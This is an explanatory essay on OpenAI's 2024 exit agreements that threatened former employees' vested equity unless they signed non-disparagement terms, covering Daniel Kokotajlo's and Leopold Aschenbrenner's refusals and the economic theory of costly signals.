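# Departing OpenAI researchers who risked their vested equity in 2024, and what their refusal signaled

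## What happened in spring 2024, and what a costly signal is

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024 as a governance researcher, and part of his job was to forecast AI progress. When he resigned, OpenAI gave him its standard exit papers, which included a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. People who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. He later valued the equity at roughly $1.7 million.

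OpenAI did not cancel the equity. In May 2024, after press reports about the exit papers, it told former employees that their equity was safe and released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo had risked his equity and was prepared to forfeit it, but he did not lose it. Some people wrote that spring as if he had, because nobody yet knew the outcome, and Kokotajlo himself wrote of "the equity I gave up."

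The episode raises three questions: what the refusal showed about the person who made it and his reasons, how journalists reported the sum, and what changed for former employees after OpenAI's messages of May 2024. Those messages are called "the release" here, and are different from the "general release", the exit document that OpenAI wanted people to sign. The answers to all three questions depend on how start-ups pay people and what they ask of departing employees.

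### Equity, vesting and tender offers

Start-ups pay their employees partly in salary and partly in equity, usually shares or options to buy shares at a low price. In 2024, OpenAI instead used profit participation units (PPUs), which are claims on the company's future profits.

Employees earn an equity grant gradually by staying at the company, a process called vesting. The usual terms, according to the law firm Orrick (2026), are four years with a one-year "cliff": nothing vests during the first year, a quarter of the grant vests at the end of it, and the rest vests month by month. Suppose an engineer joins a start-up with a grant of 4,800 units. She keeps nothing if she leaves after eleven months. If she leaves after two years, she keeps the 2,400 units that have vested and the other 2,400 go back to the company.

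Technology workers expect to lose unvested equity when they quit. But as Vox explained in May 2024, they tend to assume that vested equity belongs to them and that a company can't take it back, just as it can't take back last year's salary. This assumption is so strong that one commenter on the forum LessWrong, in a thread about Kokotajlo started by the user simeon_c, at first thought the equity at stake must be unvested. The commenter later added a correction, calling OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal" and acknowledging that the threat did concern equity employees had already earned.

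OpenAI has since changed its vesting schedule. In 2024 employees seem to have had to stay a year before any of their equity vested. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Kokotajlo recalled a colleague who left with nothing vested because he had been there for less than a year. By late 2025 new hires had to wait only six months, and Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, reported that the company was ending that wait too.

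Equity made up most of the expected pay of many OpenAI employees in 2024, when investors valued the company at about $80 billion. In 2025, stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee across a staff of about 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Fortune (2026) cited. That average is a poor guide to what Kokotajlo earned, because it comes from a year and a half after he left, when competition for AI researchers had pushed pay up.

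Employees who own equity in a private company often can't easily sell it. A Google employee can sell Google shares on the stock market, but shares in a private company have no such market, and US securities law often restricts their resale. According to a staff explainer from the SEC, the US securities regulator, such holdings are often illiquid, meaning hard to turn into cash, and the restricted kinds include securities from certain employee benefit plans. In practice, employees wait, sometimes for years, for a tender offer, a sale arranged by the company in which current and sometimes former staff can sell their shares.

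If the latest price is $200 a unit, the engineer's 2,400 vested units are worth $480,000 on paper. The company could hurt her by canceling the units or by barring her from every tender offer, which would leave her with no practical way to sell them. Both possibilities came up in the OpenAI case, which is why a promise never to cancel anyone's equity did not settle the matter for every former employee.

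The equity's paper value is also uncertain. In July 2026 Andrew Ho, a researcher who had just left OpenAI after eight months, publicly urged his former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they were eligible. He thought the company's valuation could plausibly fall by half after it went public (Fortune, 2026). Any dollar value for OpenAI equity, including Kokotajlo's $1.7 million, is therefore an estimate of what a buyer would pay in a future sale.

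### Secrecy and silence

McGraw Hill's *Four Things You Should Know about Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2023) describes a non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, as a legally enforceable agreement to keep certain information confidential. Technology companies routinely use NDAs for visitors as well as staff. One participant in the LessWrong thread said he had signed about three with OpenAI alone, for a month's work there, an event and a talk at the office.

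A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to speak ill of someone. The U.S. Code's *Speak Out Act*, a 2022 federal law about harassment disputes, distinguishes it from a non-disclosure clause, in which the parties agree not to disclose or discuss particular conduct or information. In a non-disparagement clause, at least one party agrees not to make "a negative statement about another party" in connection with the agreement or dispute. That definition has no exception for statements that are true or facts that are already public. Such clauses often have no time limit, according to IRMI's *nondisparagement clause*, an entry in a glossary of insurance and risk terms. They may also be mutual, binding the employer too. OpenAI made an exception for mutual clauses when it released its former employees from their non-disparagement clauses.

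An NDA and a non-disparagement clause prohibit different things. A former employee who admiringly told a friend how an unreleased model works would break an NDA but disparage nobody. Calling the company's conduct reckless after reading a public news story about it would break a non-disparagement clause, even though it reveals no secret.

OpenAI's exit papers contained both kinds of promise, and a further term forbade people to acknowledge that the agreement existed, which made the arrangement hard for outsiders to see. This secrecy also encouraged imprecise descriptions of the agreement, which have persisted. Much of the early coverage called it an NDA, and when Patel said "lifetime non-disclosure" in the 2025 interview, Kokotajlo interrupted to correct the term.

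Kokotajlo had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined OpenAI, and they still bound him after he left in April 2024. "But I didn't take on any additional obligations when I left," he wrote on LessWrong. By refusing to sign, he remained free to criticize the company, but he gained no right to reveal its secrets.

### The order of events

- April 2024: Kokotajlo resigned, telling his team by email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly," and refused to sign the exit papers.
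- 17 May: Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, an article for the news site Vox, revealed the exit terms.
- 18 May: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized on X. It was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company, he wrote, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) recounted.
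- 22 May: Vox published the company documents behind the story, some of them with executives' signatures.
- 23 May: OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units," in a message that Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quoted.
- 4 June: The New York Times printed the figure of roughly $1.7 million, in a report about a group of OpenAI insiders that the NZ Herald reprinted.

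The first article appeared just after Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, had resigned. Leike's first statement said only "I resigned," and outsiders were guessing why departing employees said so little. Piper's explanation was that former employees had signed a contract that forbade them to criticize the company.

For weeks after Kokotajlo refused, until the first article appeared, he had no public outcry to lean on and no assurance from OpenAI that his equity was safe. OpenAI reversed its position six days after the article. The Times reported the $1.7 million figure twelve days after that, when OpenAI had already promised not to touch the money.

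### Costly signals

When Kokotajlo wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, a stranger had no way to check whether he meant it. Someone who held a grudge or wanted attention could have written the same sentence without giving anything up. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly in markets where one side knows more than the other.

Used cars are the standard example of a costly signal. A dealer knows which of his cars are sound, but the buyer does not. Every dealer will call his car a good one, so the buyer learns nothing from hearing it. Suppose one dealer offers to pay for any repair in the first year. This will probably cost him little if the car is sound, but he will have to pay for expensive repairs, such as a new gearbox, if it is a wreck. A dealer with a wreck would be foolish to make the same offer, so the warranty gives the buyer evidence that the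 car is sound.

The warranty is a costly signal: an act that tells observers something about a person because someone of a different kind would lose too much by copying it. The economist Michael Spence worked out the theory, and Stanford (2001) used the car dealer to explain it when Spence shared that year's Nobel memorial prize in economics. Spence's own main case was education, which a job applicant may use to show ability that an employer cannot observe directly. According to the summary by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awards the prize, the better-informed side takes "costly actions" to pass on information credibly, and Spence showed when this works. If repairs were so cheap that the owner of a wreck could also afford to offer the warranty, it would not help the buyer tell a good car from a bad one.

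Policy writers use the term a little differently. A 2023 brief on AI from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that would bring the sender a political, reputational or monetary loss if they backed down from a promise or threat. That definition suits governments, whose signals are often commitments about the future. It fits Kokotajlo less well than the economists' definition does, because he had made no threat to back down from and the loss he expected would come from the refusal itself.

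A car dealer's warranty is informative even if the car never breaks down, because the dealer risked a repair bill when he offered it. In the same way, OpenAI's later decision to leave the equity alone does not by itself make the refusal meaningless. Its meaning depends on what Kokotajlo believed when he refused, including how likely he thought he was to lose the equity. He told Patel that he had expected "a little news story at some point" and some sympathy from people who worry about AI safety, and that the uproar and the support from OpenAI's own employees surprised him.

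The dealer offers his warranty to persuade a buyer, whereas Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong that he wanted to keep the ability to criticize the company later. He added that he was not yet sure what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention." The CSET brief notes that not all signals are intentional. An act can be good evidence about a person who never meant it as a message, and may be better evidence because he did not choose it for its effect on an audience.

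## How OpenAI's exit papers put earned equity at risk

OpenAI's power over departing employees came from papers they had accepted when they joined. Employees held their units through Aestas, a holding company with one set of rules for everybody. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a departing employee had 60 days to sign "a general release of claims" or the company would cancel her units. A separate clause already canceled unvested units at departure, so the 60-day rule could affect only equity she had earned.

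The engineer from the earlier example leaves with 2,400 vested units worth $480,000 on paper. If she doesn't sign within 60 days, she loses all of them. The cancellation is backdated to the day she left, so she must also pay back any profits she has received on those units since then.

### What the general release contained

People usually understand a general release as a promise not to sue over, say, an unpaid bonus or an unfair dismissal. The Aestas agreement also described it as a waiver of claims, covering matters up to the time of departure, and the clause did not mention criticism of the company. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". The agreement set three limits on what OpenAI could put in the release, including one that protected a former employee's right to indemnification, and none concerned speech. A new hire who read the clause closely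 could reasonably have expected to sign a short waiver.

The document that OpenAI (2024) gave departing employees contained a waiver of claims for discrimination, retaliation, defamation and whistleblowing, among many others. It also contained a promise not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise also covered statements about OpenAI's officers, employees and equity holders, so criticizing an investor could have been a breach. The promise had no end date and no exception for true statements, and OpenAI made no similar promise in return.

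The same clause also barred the employee from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with "current or prospective employees", suppliers and investors. Read broadly, that might have covered advising a friend not to take a job there.

The employee also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever". She could show them only to her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, meaning her spouse or partner, parents and children. Telling her brother would have been a breach, and she would have been liable if her mother mentioned the terms to a neighbor.

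The exit papers still let former employees give information to government agencies, obey court orders and use rights that the law does not let people sign away, including some rights to act together with colleagues. But they had to give up any money from OpenAI that a government investigation might win for them.

In return for these promises, the employee got only permission to keep her vested units. If OpenAI established that she had broken the secrecy or non-disparagement terms, it could take the units back and claim damages and legal costs. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this liability had no upper limit and could have ruined people financially. The wording supports that reading, since it made the signer liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". Someone who refused to sign could lose her equity within 60 days, while someone who signed could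 lose it at any time in her life unless she stayed quiet.

### Seven days to decide

The Aestas agreement gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but the release OpenAI sent them became void unless they signed it within seven. Vox reviewed two cases with this deadline. One employee asked for another week to read the documents, and a company representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks, and OpenAI replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

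Under the written terms, a departing employee who missed the seven-day deadline lost only the chance to sign that copy of the release. OpenAI could have sent a new copy, and the employee's units were not at risk until day 60. But those emails linked the seven-day deadline to the loss of equity, and someone reading them had little reason to know the actual terms.

Everyone who signed had to acknowledge that they had "been advised to consult with legal counsel" and were signing "voluntarily, without any duress". But the short deadline made this advice hard to follow. An employee had a week to find an available lawyer who understood equity in private companies. That lawyer would have had to read more than the release, because the exit letter also referred to two company agreements and the employee's own grant papers, and the threat to the units depended on how all these documents worked together.

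Most former employees gave in and signed, according to Vox. Fortune (2024) quoted one who had left just over a year earlier and signed "for no other reason" than to avoid losing equity.

### Exclusion from tender offers

One former employee declined to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer, who challenged it. OpenAI then sent him new papers, replacing the threat that he could lose his units with a threat that, unless he signed, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He described the company's methods to Vox as a "legal retaliation toolbox".

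The Aestas agreement gave OpenAI wide authority to exclude people from tender offers. The manager of Aestas, an OpenAI company, decided when a tender offer took place, at what price, and who could sell. Unit holders also needed the company's consent to transfer units, so an excluded person could not sell to a private buyer without it. She would still have been entitled to a share of any profits that Aestas paid out, but the agreement's first page carried a notice that the company "may never make a profit".

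Exclusion would therefore have come close to cancellation, yet OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity.

Former employees already had worse access to tender offers than current staff, regardless of what they had signed. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) described rounds in mid-2021 and spring 2023, and a third that ended in March 2024. Former employees typically sold months after current ones. In at least two rounds, they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell $10 million. At those limits, someone with $6 million of vested units could sell everything in one round while employed but would need three after leaving. People who had joined competitors formed a separate group that sold directly to OpenAI or to buyers it had approved. Fortune (2024)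 reported that OpenAI loosened these rules later that year.

In an internal document, OpenAI said it handled former employees separately to avoid delaying sales by current staff, and to learn how much those staff wanted to sell before it committed to terms for everyone else. It said it kept people at competitors apart because the law required it to share the same information with every participant in a tender offer. In earlier rounds, that information had included detailed financial data and unannounced negotiations with Microsoft. This is a plausible reason for keeping a rival's employees out of the main sale, but it does not explain why a person's access should depend on a promise not to criticize the company.

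OpenAI told CNBC that it had offered "all eligible current and former employees" the chance to sell at the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure". Neither Vox nor CNBC reported that the company had excluded anyone from a sale for refusing to sign. But this assurance was limited, because OpenAI decided who was eligible. According to CNBC, the exit papers also made access to sales depend on compliance with company policies "as determined by OpenAI".

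### Redemption at "fair market value"

OpenAI's third way to pressure former employees was to buy them out against their will. Under the Aestas agreement, the company could redeem a former employee's units at any time, "in its sole and absolute discretion", for their fair market value in cash.

Former employees told CNBC they were worried about being forced to sell their units at a fair price. Whenever they received a grant of units, they had to send the IRS a form giving its fair market value as $0, and they had asked OpenAI whether this meant the company could take their units for nothing.

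The two values can differ, because a claim on future profits can be worth nothing on the day of the grant and a great deal three years later. Fair market value ordinarily means what a buyer would pay at the time of the sale, and OpenAI had been arranging sales at high prices. Redeeming the engineer's units at $0 while others were selling theirs for $200 would have been hard to defend. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

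A forced sale could have hurt a former employee even at a fair price, because it would have ended her stake. OpenAI's valuation nearly doubled between the spring of 2024 and that October, when it reached $157 billion. Someone bought out in the spring would have missed that increase.

A harsher clause in the agreement let OpenAI require a former employee to withdraw from Aestas if it decided in good faith that her continued membership would be "materially adverse" to the company's interests. It could then reduce her units to zero. This condition differs from Vox's summary, which described the power as covering anyone the company had terminated. It may be more worrying for a critic, since a company could try to argue that an owner who attacks it in public is harming its interests. No one has reported that OpenAI used the clause in this way.

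### Could OpenAI have enforced the threat?

No court appears to have ruled on the exit papers. OpenAI abandoned the main terms within a week of the first Vox article, and it had not canceled any units that someone could have sued to recover. In June 2024 Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor representing 15 former employees, told Gazetteer SF that he was examining "every legal option", including a lawsuit against OpenAI.

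OpenAI's best argument would have been that its employees had agreed to the condition. The units came from the start with a 60-day rule that gave the company a say over the form of the release. On this view, an employee did not fully own her vested units until she signed the release.

A lawyer for the engineer could have answered that a contract normally requires each side to give something. She gave up her right to criticize OpenAI for life, and in return received units she had already earned in two years of work. OpenAI could have replied that she would have lost the units without a release, so letting her keep them was worth $480,000 to her.

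That reply works only if the "general release" in the joining papers could include a promise of silence. A court would probably have hesitated to let OpenAI put anything it liked into the release, because OpenAI could then also have demanded a year of unpaid work. If the words had their usual meaning, the engineer could have met the condition by signing an ordinary waiver of claims, and OpenAI would have had no right to cancel her units for refusing the rest. The narrower reading seems to me closer to what a new employee would have thought she was accepting, but the phrase "acceptable to the Company" gave OpenAI an argument for the broader one.

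California law, which governed the release, might also have helped the employee. The state's Labor Code forbids employers to make workers give up a claim to wages already due as a condition of being paid, and it voids any release that breaks this rule. If vested units count as wages, OpenAI's exit papers look very much like what the rule prohibits. But the units were interests in a holding company, and their value depended on future profits, so OpenAI could have argued that they were an investment with conditions attached. The release covered claims under the Labor Code but made an exception for claims that nobody can legally waive. A claim for unpaid wages might therefore have survived even if she had signed.

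The lawyers journalists consulted mostly commented on narrower points. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", a judgment about normal practice more than a prediction of how a court would rule. Two lawyers who spoke anonymously to CNBC discussed OpenAI's treatment of people who had joined competitors. One saw a "plausible argument" for future litigation, and the other called the treatment "undue pressure". Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, thought OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from alone. He said private companies generally leave themselves a lot of discretion over how they repurchase equity.

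Brayley was talking about the company's control over resales and repurchases, which is common, while Benton-Hayes was talking about taking away equity that people had already earned, so they do not really contradict each other. Anthropic, a rival AI company, also asked at least some of its employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements, though without any known threat to their vested equity. OpenAI was different because it made people promise silence to keep pay they had already earned.

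The threat could also work without being enforceable. Suppose the engineer thought a cancellation had only a one-in-five chance of surviving a legal challenge. If she refused to sign, she would still have faced an expected loss of $96,000, before paying her lawyer. Many people would have signed at those odds, especially if they had no immediate plans to criticize the company.

### What the executives knew

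OpenAI first responded to the Vox article by saying that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day, Altman went further and acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about canceling equity, which he wrote should never have been there. He repeated that OpenAI had never used it and promised that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He also wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

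Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees a slightly different account in a message leaked to Vox. He wrote that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago". He took the blame for how long it had taken to catch. By his account, some people at OpenAI had noticed the problem in about April, several weeks before the public heard of it.

On 22 May, Vox published documents that made these accounts harder to believe. Kwon had signed an exit letter that required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, had also signed the letter, and Vox reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. All three signatures on the signature page of the Aestas agreement were Altman's.

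The signatures are stronger evidence against Kwon than against Altman. Kwon's signature is on a short letter that states the threat to vested units in one plain sentence. Altman's is on an agreement of more than fifty pages in which the 60-day rule is one clause among many, and chief executives often sign long documents without reading them closely. The clause also does not mention non-disparagement, so even a careful reader would not have learned from it what the human resources team was putting into the release, or how it answered people who asked for more time. Altman's signature shows that he had formally approved the power to cancel vested units, but not that he knew how OpenAI was using it.

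Other outlets were less cautious. Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know, and Business Insider's *Silicon Valley doesn't seem to be buying Sam Altman's NDA pleas* (2024) collected sceptical reactions from technology workers. Both relied on the Vox documents, so neither added new evidence about what he knew.

Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge. Kwon did not directly answer, but he apologized for "the distress this has caused great people who have worked hard for us" and said the company had been working to fix the problem as quickly as possible. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether Altman's statements contradicted his signature. In a fuller statement, the company said it was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now, and that the language did not reflect its values.

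The most serious accusation came a year later from Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, in a court declaration supporting a brief that twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, had asked to submit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, quoted Markov's claim that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about the exit agreements, including what he knew and his part in them. Markov called him "a person of low integrity". According to Futurism, Markov was referring to an all-hands meeting, shortly before Vox published the documents, at which Altman denied knowing about the clause.

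Markov could testify to what Altman told the staff, but his conclusion that Altman was lying seems to rest largely on the same signatures everyone else had seen, and it has the same weakness. He was working for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on his allegations about Altman. In its statement, it defended the planned restructuring and pointed out that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic.

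The judge rejected the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions then before her. She did not rule on whether Markov was right. When the case reached trial in 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Altman about his integrity and whether he had a history of being "deceptive" in business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's team also spent considerable time on the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023, six months before the exit papers became public.

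## Who refused to sign, and how much each stood to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo and his wife decided together not to sign. In a thread on X on 4 June 2024, he wrote that they had "thought hard about it" and decided that his freedom to speak up later mattered more than the equity. He told Patel in 2025 that they also talked to friends and got legal advice, and that their refusal "wasn't a foregone conclusion."

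According to the thread, the exit papers and his communications with OpenAI made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days unless he signed. He told the company he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical. OpenAI, he wrote, "accepted my decision, and we parted ways."

His ethical objection would have applied even if he had never planned to criticize OpenAI. On LessWrong that spring, he had mentioned only wanting to stay free to criticize the company. By June, OpenAI had backed down and he was helping to organize an open letter against such agreements, so he had a reason to stress the principle. But he said he had raised the objection with OpenAI when he left, and the company could have contradicted him if he hadn't.

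### The case for signing anyway

One argument Kokotajlo found very powerful was that he could sign, keep the equity and criticize OpenAI anyway, because the company would hardly dare to sue a former employee over a blog post. He imagined that many people who left had accepted it.

Patel thought the threat to the equity was, in retrospect, an obvious bluff, because OpenAI would have to back down as soon as somebody told a journalist. Kokotajlo had been much less sure. He didn't know the law, and he thought the terms might be standard practice. He said non-disparagement agreements are fairly common in technology companies, though employers more often offer a bonus for signing than threaten equity the employee already has.

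He was also afraid of being sued. "I was so afraid during that whole process," he said, adding that he had been more afraid than he needed to be. He worried especially about breaking the law by accident. Someone that afraid would have found it hard to sign a promise, break it and trust OpenAI not to react. He still had confidentiality obligations from when he joined, so refusing did not remove all the legal risk, but it meant OpenAI could not sue him for breaking a promise never to criticize it.

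The experience shaped his views on whistleblower law. He told Patel that Congress or other lawmakers should at least make it clearly legal for employees to warn the government about a dangerous AI project. He thought this would persuade some people to speak up even if the law did not protect them from retaliation.

### How much the money mattered to him

In 2025, Kokotajlo told Patel that he had "plenty of money" after two years at OpenAI and that the equity made basically no difference to his family's well-being. By then he knew that OpenAI had not canceled it. But he had also written "we are doing fine" on LessWrong in spring 2024, in a comment where he described the equity as something he had given up.

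His forecasts about AI gave him another reason to care less about the money. In the New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted, he put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2027 at 50%, and he thought there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Someone who believes this has less reason to save for retirement. Kokotajlo told Patel that he had asked himself whether, "after it's all over", he would rather have the extra money or something else, but he didn't finish the sentence.

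In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one person argued that wealth would be useless after a singularity, a sudden transformation by superhuman AI. That reasoning works better for money Kokotajlo would have spent on himself in old age than for money he could have given away soon. Another commenter replied that people might want money now to fund work on AI safety. Kokotajlo could have used his equity for that, but only after selling it in a tender offer.

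Kokotajlo wrote in a thread started by simeon_c, "Yeah idk whether the sacrifice was worth it." Another commenter asked whether his ability to speak freely was worth more than the good he could have done by donating the money. Someone answered that it very probably was, because people who have signed a non-disparagement agreement with a leading AI company should not hold leadership or policy jobs in AI safety. This commenter thought Kokotajlo had a decent chance of getting such a job and that few people were suited to the work.

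### What "85% of my family's net worth" meant

Kokotajlo's first public estimate was that the equity "probably would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least." When a commenter asked whether that net worth included the equity, he confirmed that it did, meaning the family had another $15 for every $85 of equity.

In June 2024 he told the Times that the equity was worth about $1.7 million. The table combines this sum with the percentage to show how much depended on the commenter's question.

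| | If the total includes the equity (his answer) | If the total leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Equity at risk | $1.7 million | $1.7 million |
| Everything else the family had | $0.3 million | $2.0 million |
| Total | $2.0 million | $3.7 million |
| Share of the total at risk | 85% | 46% |

A family with $2.0 million left could live on its savings for many years, while one with $0.3 million left would need an income fairly soon.

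These sums are only illustrative, because Kokotajlo gave the percentage and the dollar figure on separate occasions, may have used a different price for each, and called the value of the equity unclear. He also wrote "at least" with the percentage, so if the $1.7 million was right, the family had at most $0.3 million left.

The couple were prepared to forfeit most of what they had, even if he had misjudged the price of the equity by a factor of two. Suppose the family had $0.3 million apart from the equity. If the units were worth half what he thought, they would still have made up 74% of the total, and if they were worth twice as much, 92%. Patel's figure of "at least $2 million" would make it 87%.

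However, net worth leaves out future earnings. Kokotajlo was 31 and had just spent two years at one of the world's best-known AI companies, so he could expect to find well-paid work. Losing 85% of his savings would have hurt him less than it would hurt someone about to retire.

### Why the equity had no firm price

The last tender offer was the best guide to a unit's price. Kokotajlo's units, at $1.7 million, were within the $2 million limit on sales by former employees, so he could have sold them all in one round if OpenAI let him take part. If OpenAI had barred him from selling, the units would have been worth far less to him, even if the company never canceled them.

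Holders had few other ways to use their units. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and became head of research at METR, an organization that tests AI models. She wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that OpenAI did not let her donate her equity, put it into a charitable fund or give it to another employee. She instead made a legally binding pledge in September 2021 to donate 80% of it, and she sold all of it in 2023.

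OpenAI also capped the profit a unit could earn, whereas shares in an ordinary company have no such limit. The cap made it hard to work out what a unit was worth from the company's valuation of about $80 billion.

Kokotajlo was also risking any future gains on his equity. OpenAI's valuation nearly doubled by October 2024. If unit prices had kept pace, his $1.7 million would have become about $3.3 million within months of his April departure.

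### Leopold Aschenbrenner's refusal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had been at OpenAI for less than a year, was the colleague Kokotajlo remembered leaving with nothing vested. He worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him shortly before Kokotajlo resigned.

Aschenbrenner told Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had accused him of leaking information in a planning document he had shared with outside researchers. He said the company had also told him that it would have given him only a warning if he had not already received one over a memo about poor security. He had shown that memo to board members.

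Leopold Aschenbrenner was just short of his vesting cliff, so he would normally have left with no equity. OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed. He refused, saying that "freedom is priceless", though he put the equity's value at "close to a million dollars".

OpenAI offered Aschenbrenner something he had not yet earned, but threatened to take away equity Kokotajlo already had. Aschenbrenner himself called it "pretty rough" to make vested equity depend on signing, but said that a severance agreement might be different. Employers often pay departing staff in return for promises, and those who decline are no worse off than if they had received no offer.

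Kokotajlo believed that Aschenbrenner "just actually lost" his equity and that OpenAI had felt no need to back down because its legal position was so much better. Neither he nor Patel knew for certain. Aschenbrenner's own account fits this belief, since he said he had not signed and mentioned no later offer. OpenAI's May 2024 promise would not have helped him because it covered only vested units. His refusal therefore probably cost him almost a million dollars, while Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end.

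Kokotajlo did not yet know what he wanted to say about OpenAI, whereas Aschenbrenner soon described what he saw as the company's security failings in a long public interview. When Patel suggested that someone who had signed presumably couldn't have given that interview, Aschenbrenner answered, "Quite possibly not. I don't know."

### Did everyone before Kokotajlo sign?

Kokotajlo was not the first person to turn down OpenAI's exit agreement, because Aschenbrenner had refused a little earlier, but he could have been the first to do so with vested equity at stake. People have often said that everyone signed until Kokotajlo refused. Patel told him that "nobody had done this before" and asked why he was the first to call OpenAI's bluff. A few minutes later, Patel said he knew of at least one other person who had made the same choice, meaning Aschenbrenner.

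Vox did not name the former employee in its documents who hired a lawyer and then received a second set of papers. He may have been Kokotajlo, so anyone who counts them as two refusers may be counting one man twice. Patel attributed to Kokotajlo an exchange with an OpenAI representative that Vox had published, and Kokotajlo did not correct him. However, Kokotajlo's thread of 4 June mentions no second set of papers and gives the impression that OpenAI accepted his refusal with little resistance.

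Vox also described what OpenAI did to "those who persisted", which suggests that there were several. OpenAI's statement of 22 May also suggested this, saying the company had never taken away vested equity "even when people didn't sign the departure documents", but it gave no number or dates. OpenAI may have been referring to Kokotajlo and a few others who had left that spring, or to people who had simply let the deadline pass.

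Anyone who had refused in, say, 2021 would have had good reason to keep quiet, because they would still have owned units and OpenAI would still have decided whether they could sell them. The lack of earlier stories is therefore weak evidence that nobody refused earlier. It became somewhat stronger after the Vox articles, when speaking up was safer and people were looking for others who had not signed. Kokotajlo is the first person publicly known by name to have refused with vested equity at stake, but the evidence doesn't establish that he was the first to do so.

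### Who signed, and who was never bound

At the end of May 2024, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. The estimate relied on an incomplete list of former staff rather than signed agreements, so it shows roughly how many people OpenAI could have asked. It also includes people who never faced Kokotajlo's choice. One commenter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was still only a non-profit, had signed an exit agreement but had no equity to lose.

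The post counted seven people who had publicly said that the terms did not bind them, but it described only Kokotajlo as having received the agreement and declined it. Cullen O'Keefe, Gretchen Krueger and Evan Hubinger were also free of the terms, though the post did not establish whether they had refused to sign or had never received the papers. Krueger resigned on 14 May 2024, three days before the first Vox article. Even if OpenAI did send her the papers, it abandoned the threat before much of her 60 days had passed.

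Geoffrey Irving, Chris Painter and Remco Zwetsloot also came off the post's list of people who might be bound, after they reported that they had not signed. Zwetsloot left in 2018, a year before OpenAI introduced the provision about canceling equity. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper wrote in the comments that OpenAI had not offered Irving the agreement, which she took as some evidence that the company had not always required it.

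Barnes did sign. She wrote that she was "pretty sure" it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her from selling it. She had also assumed that the non-disparagement clause couldn't cover true or reasonable criticism, because it seemed absurd to her that a company would sue over that. She said that fear of a financial penalty never influenced her decisions. The agreement probably had some effect on her anyway, because she wanted AI companies to see that she keeps her agreements and to trust her with confidential information.

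Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been subject to one of the agreements, thought some other signers might not have noticed the clause. Kokotajlo told Patel that this had happened to friends of his, who had signed on their last day without reading everything. He recalled that the warning about losing equity was at the top of the papers and the promise not to criticize OpenAI came a couple of pages later.

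## What a refusal of this kind is evidence of

The theory of costly signals began with job applicants. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who can't tell good workers from bad ones when hiring. A bad worker is worth 1 to the employer and a good one 2. Education doesn't make either better at the job, but each unit of it costs a bad worker 1, in money and effort, and a good worker half as much.

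Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A good worker who gets that much education ends up with 1.25 after her costs, which is better than the 1 she would earn without it. A poor worker would end up with only 0.5, so he goes without. The employer can now tell them apart by their education. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units would work. Below 1, poor workers would get the education too, and above 2 even good workers wouldn't.

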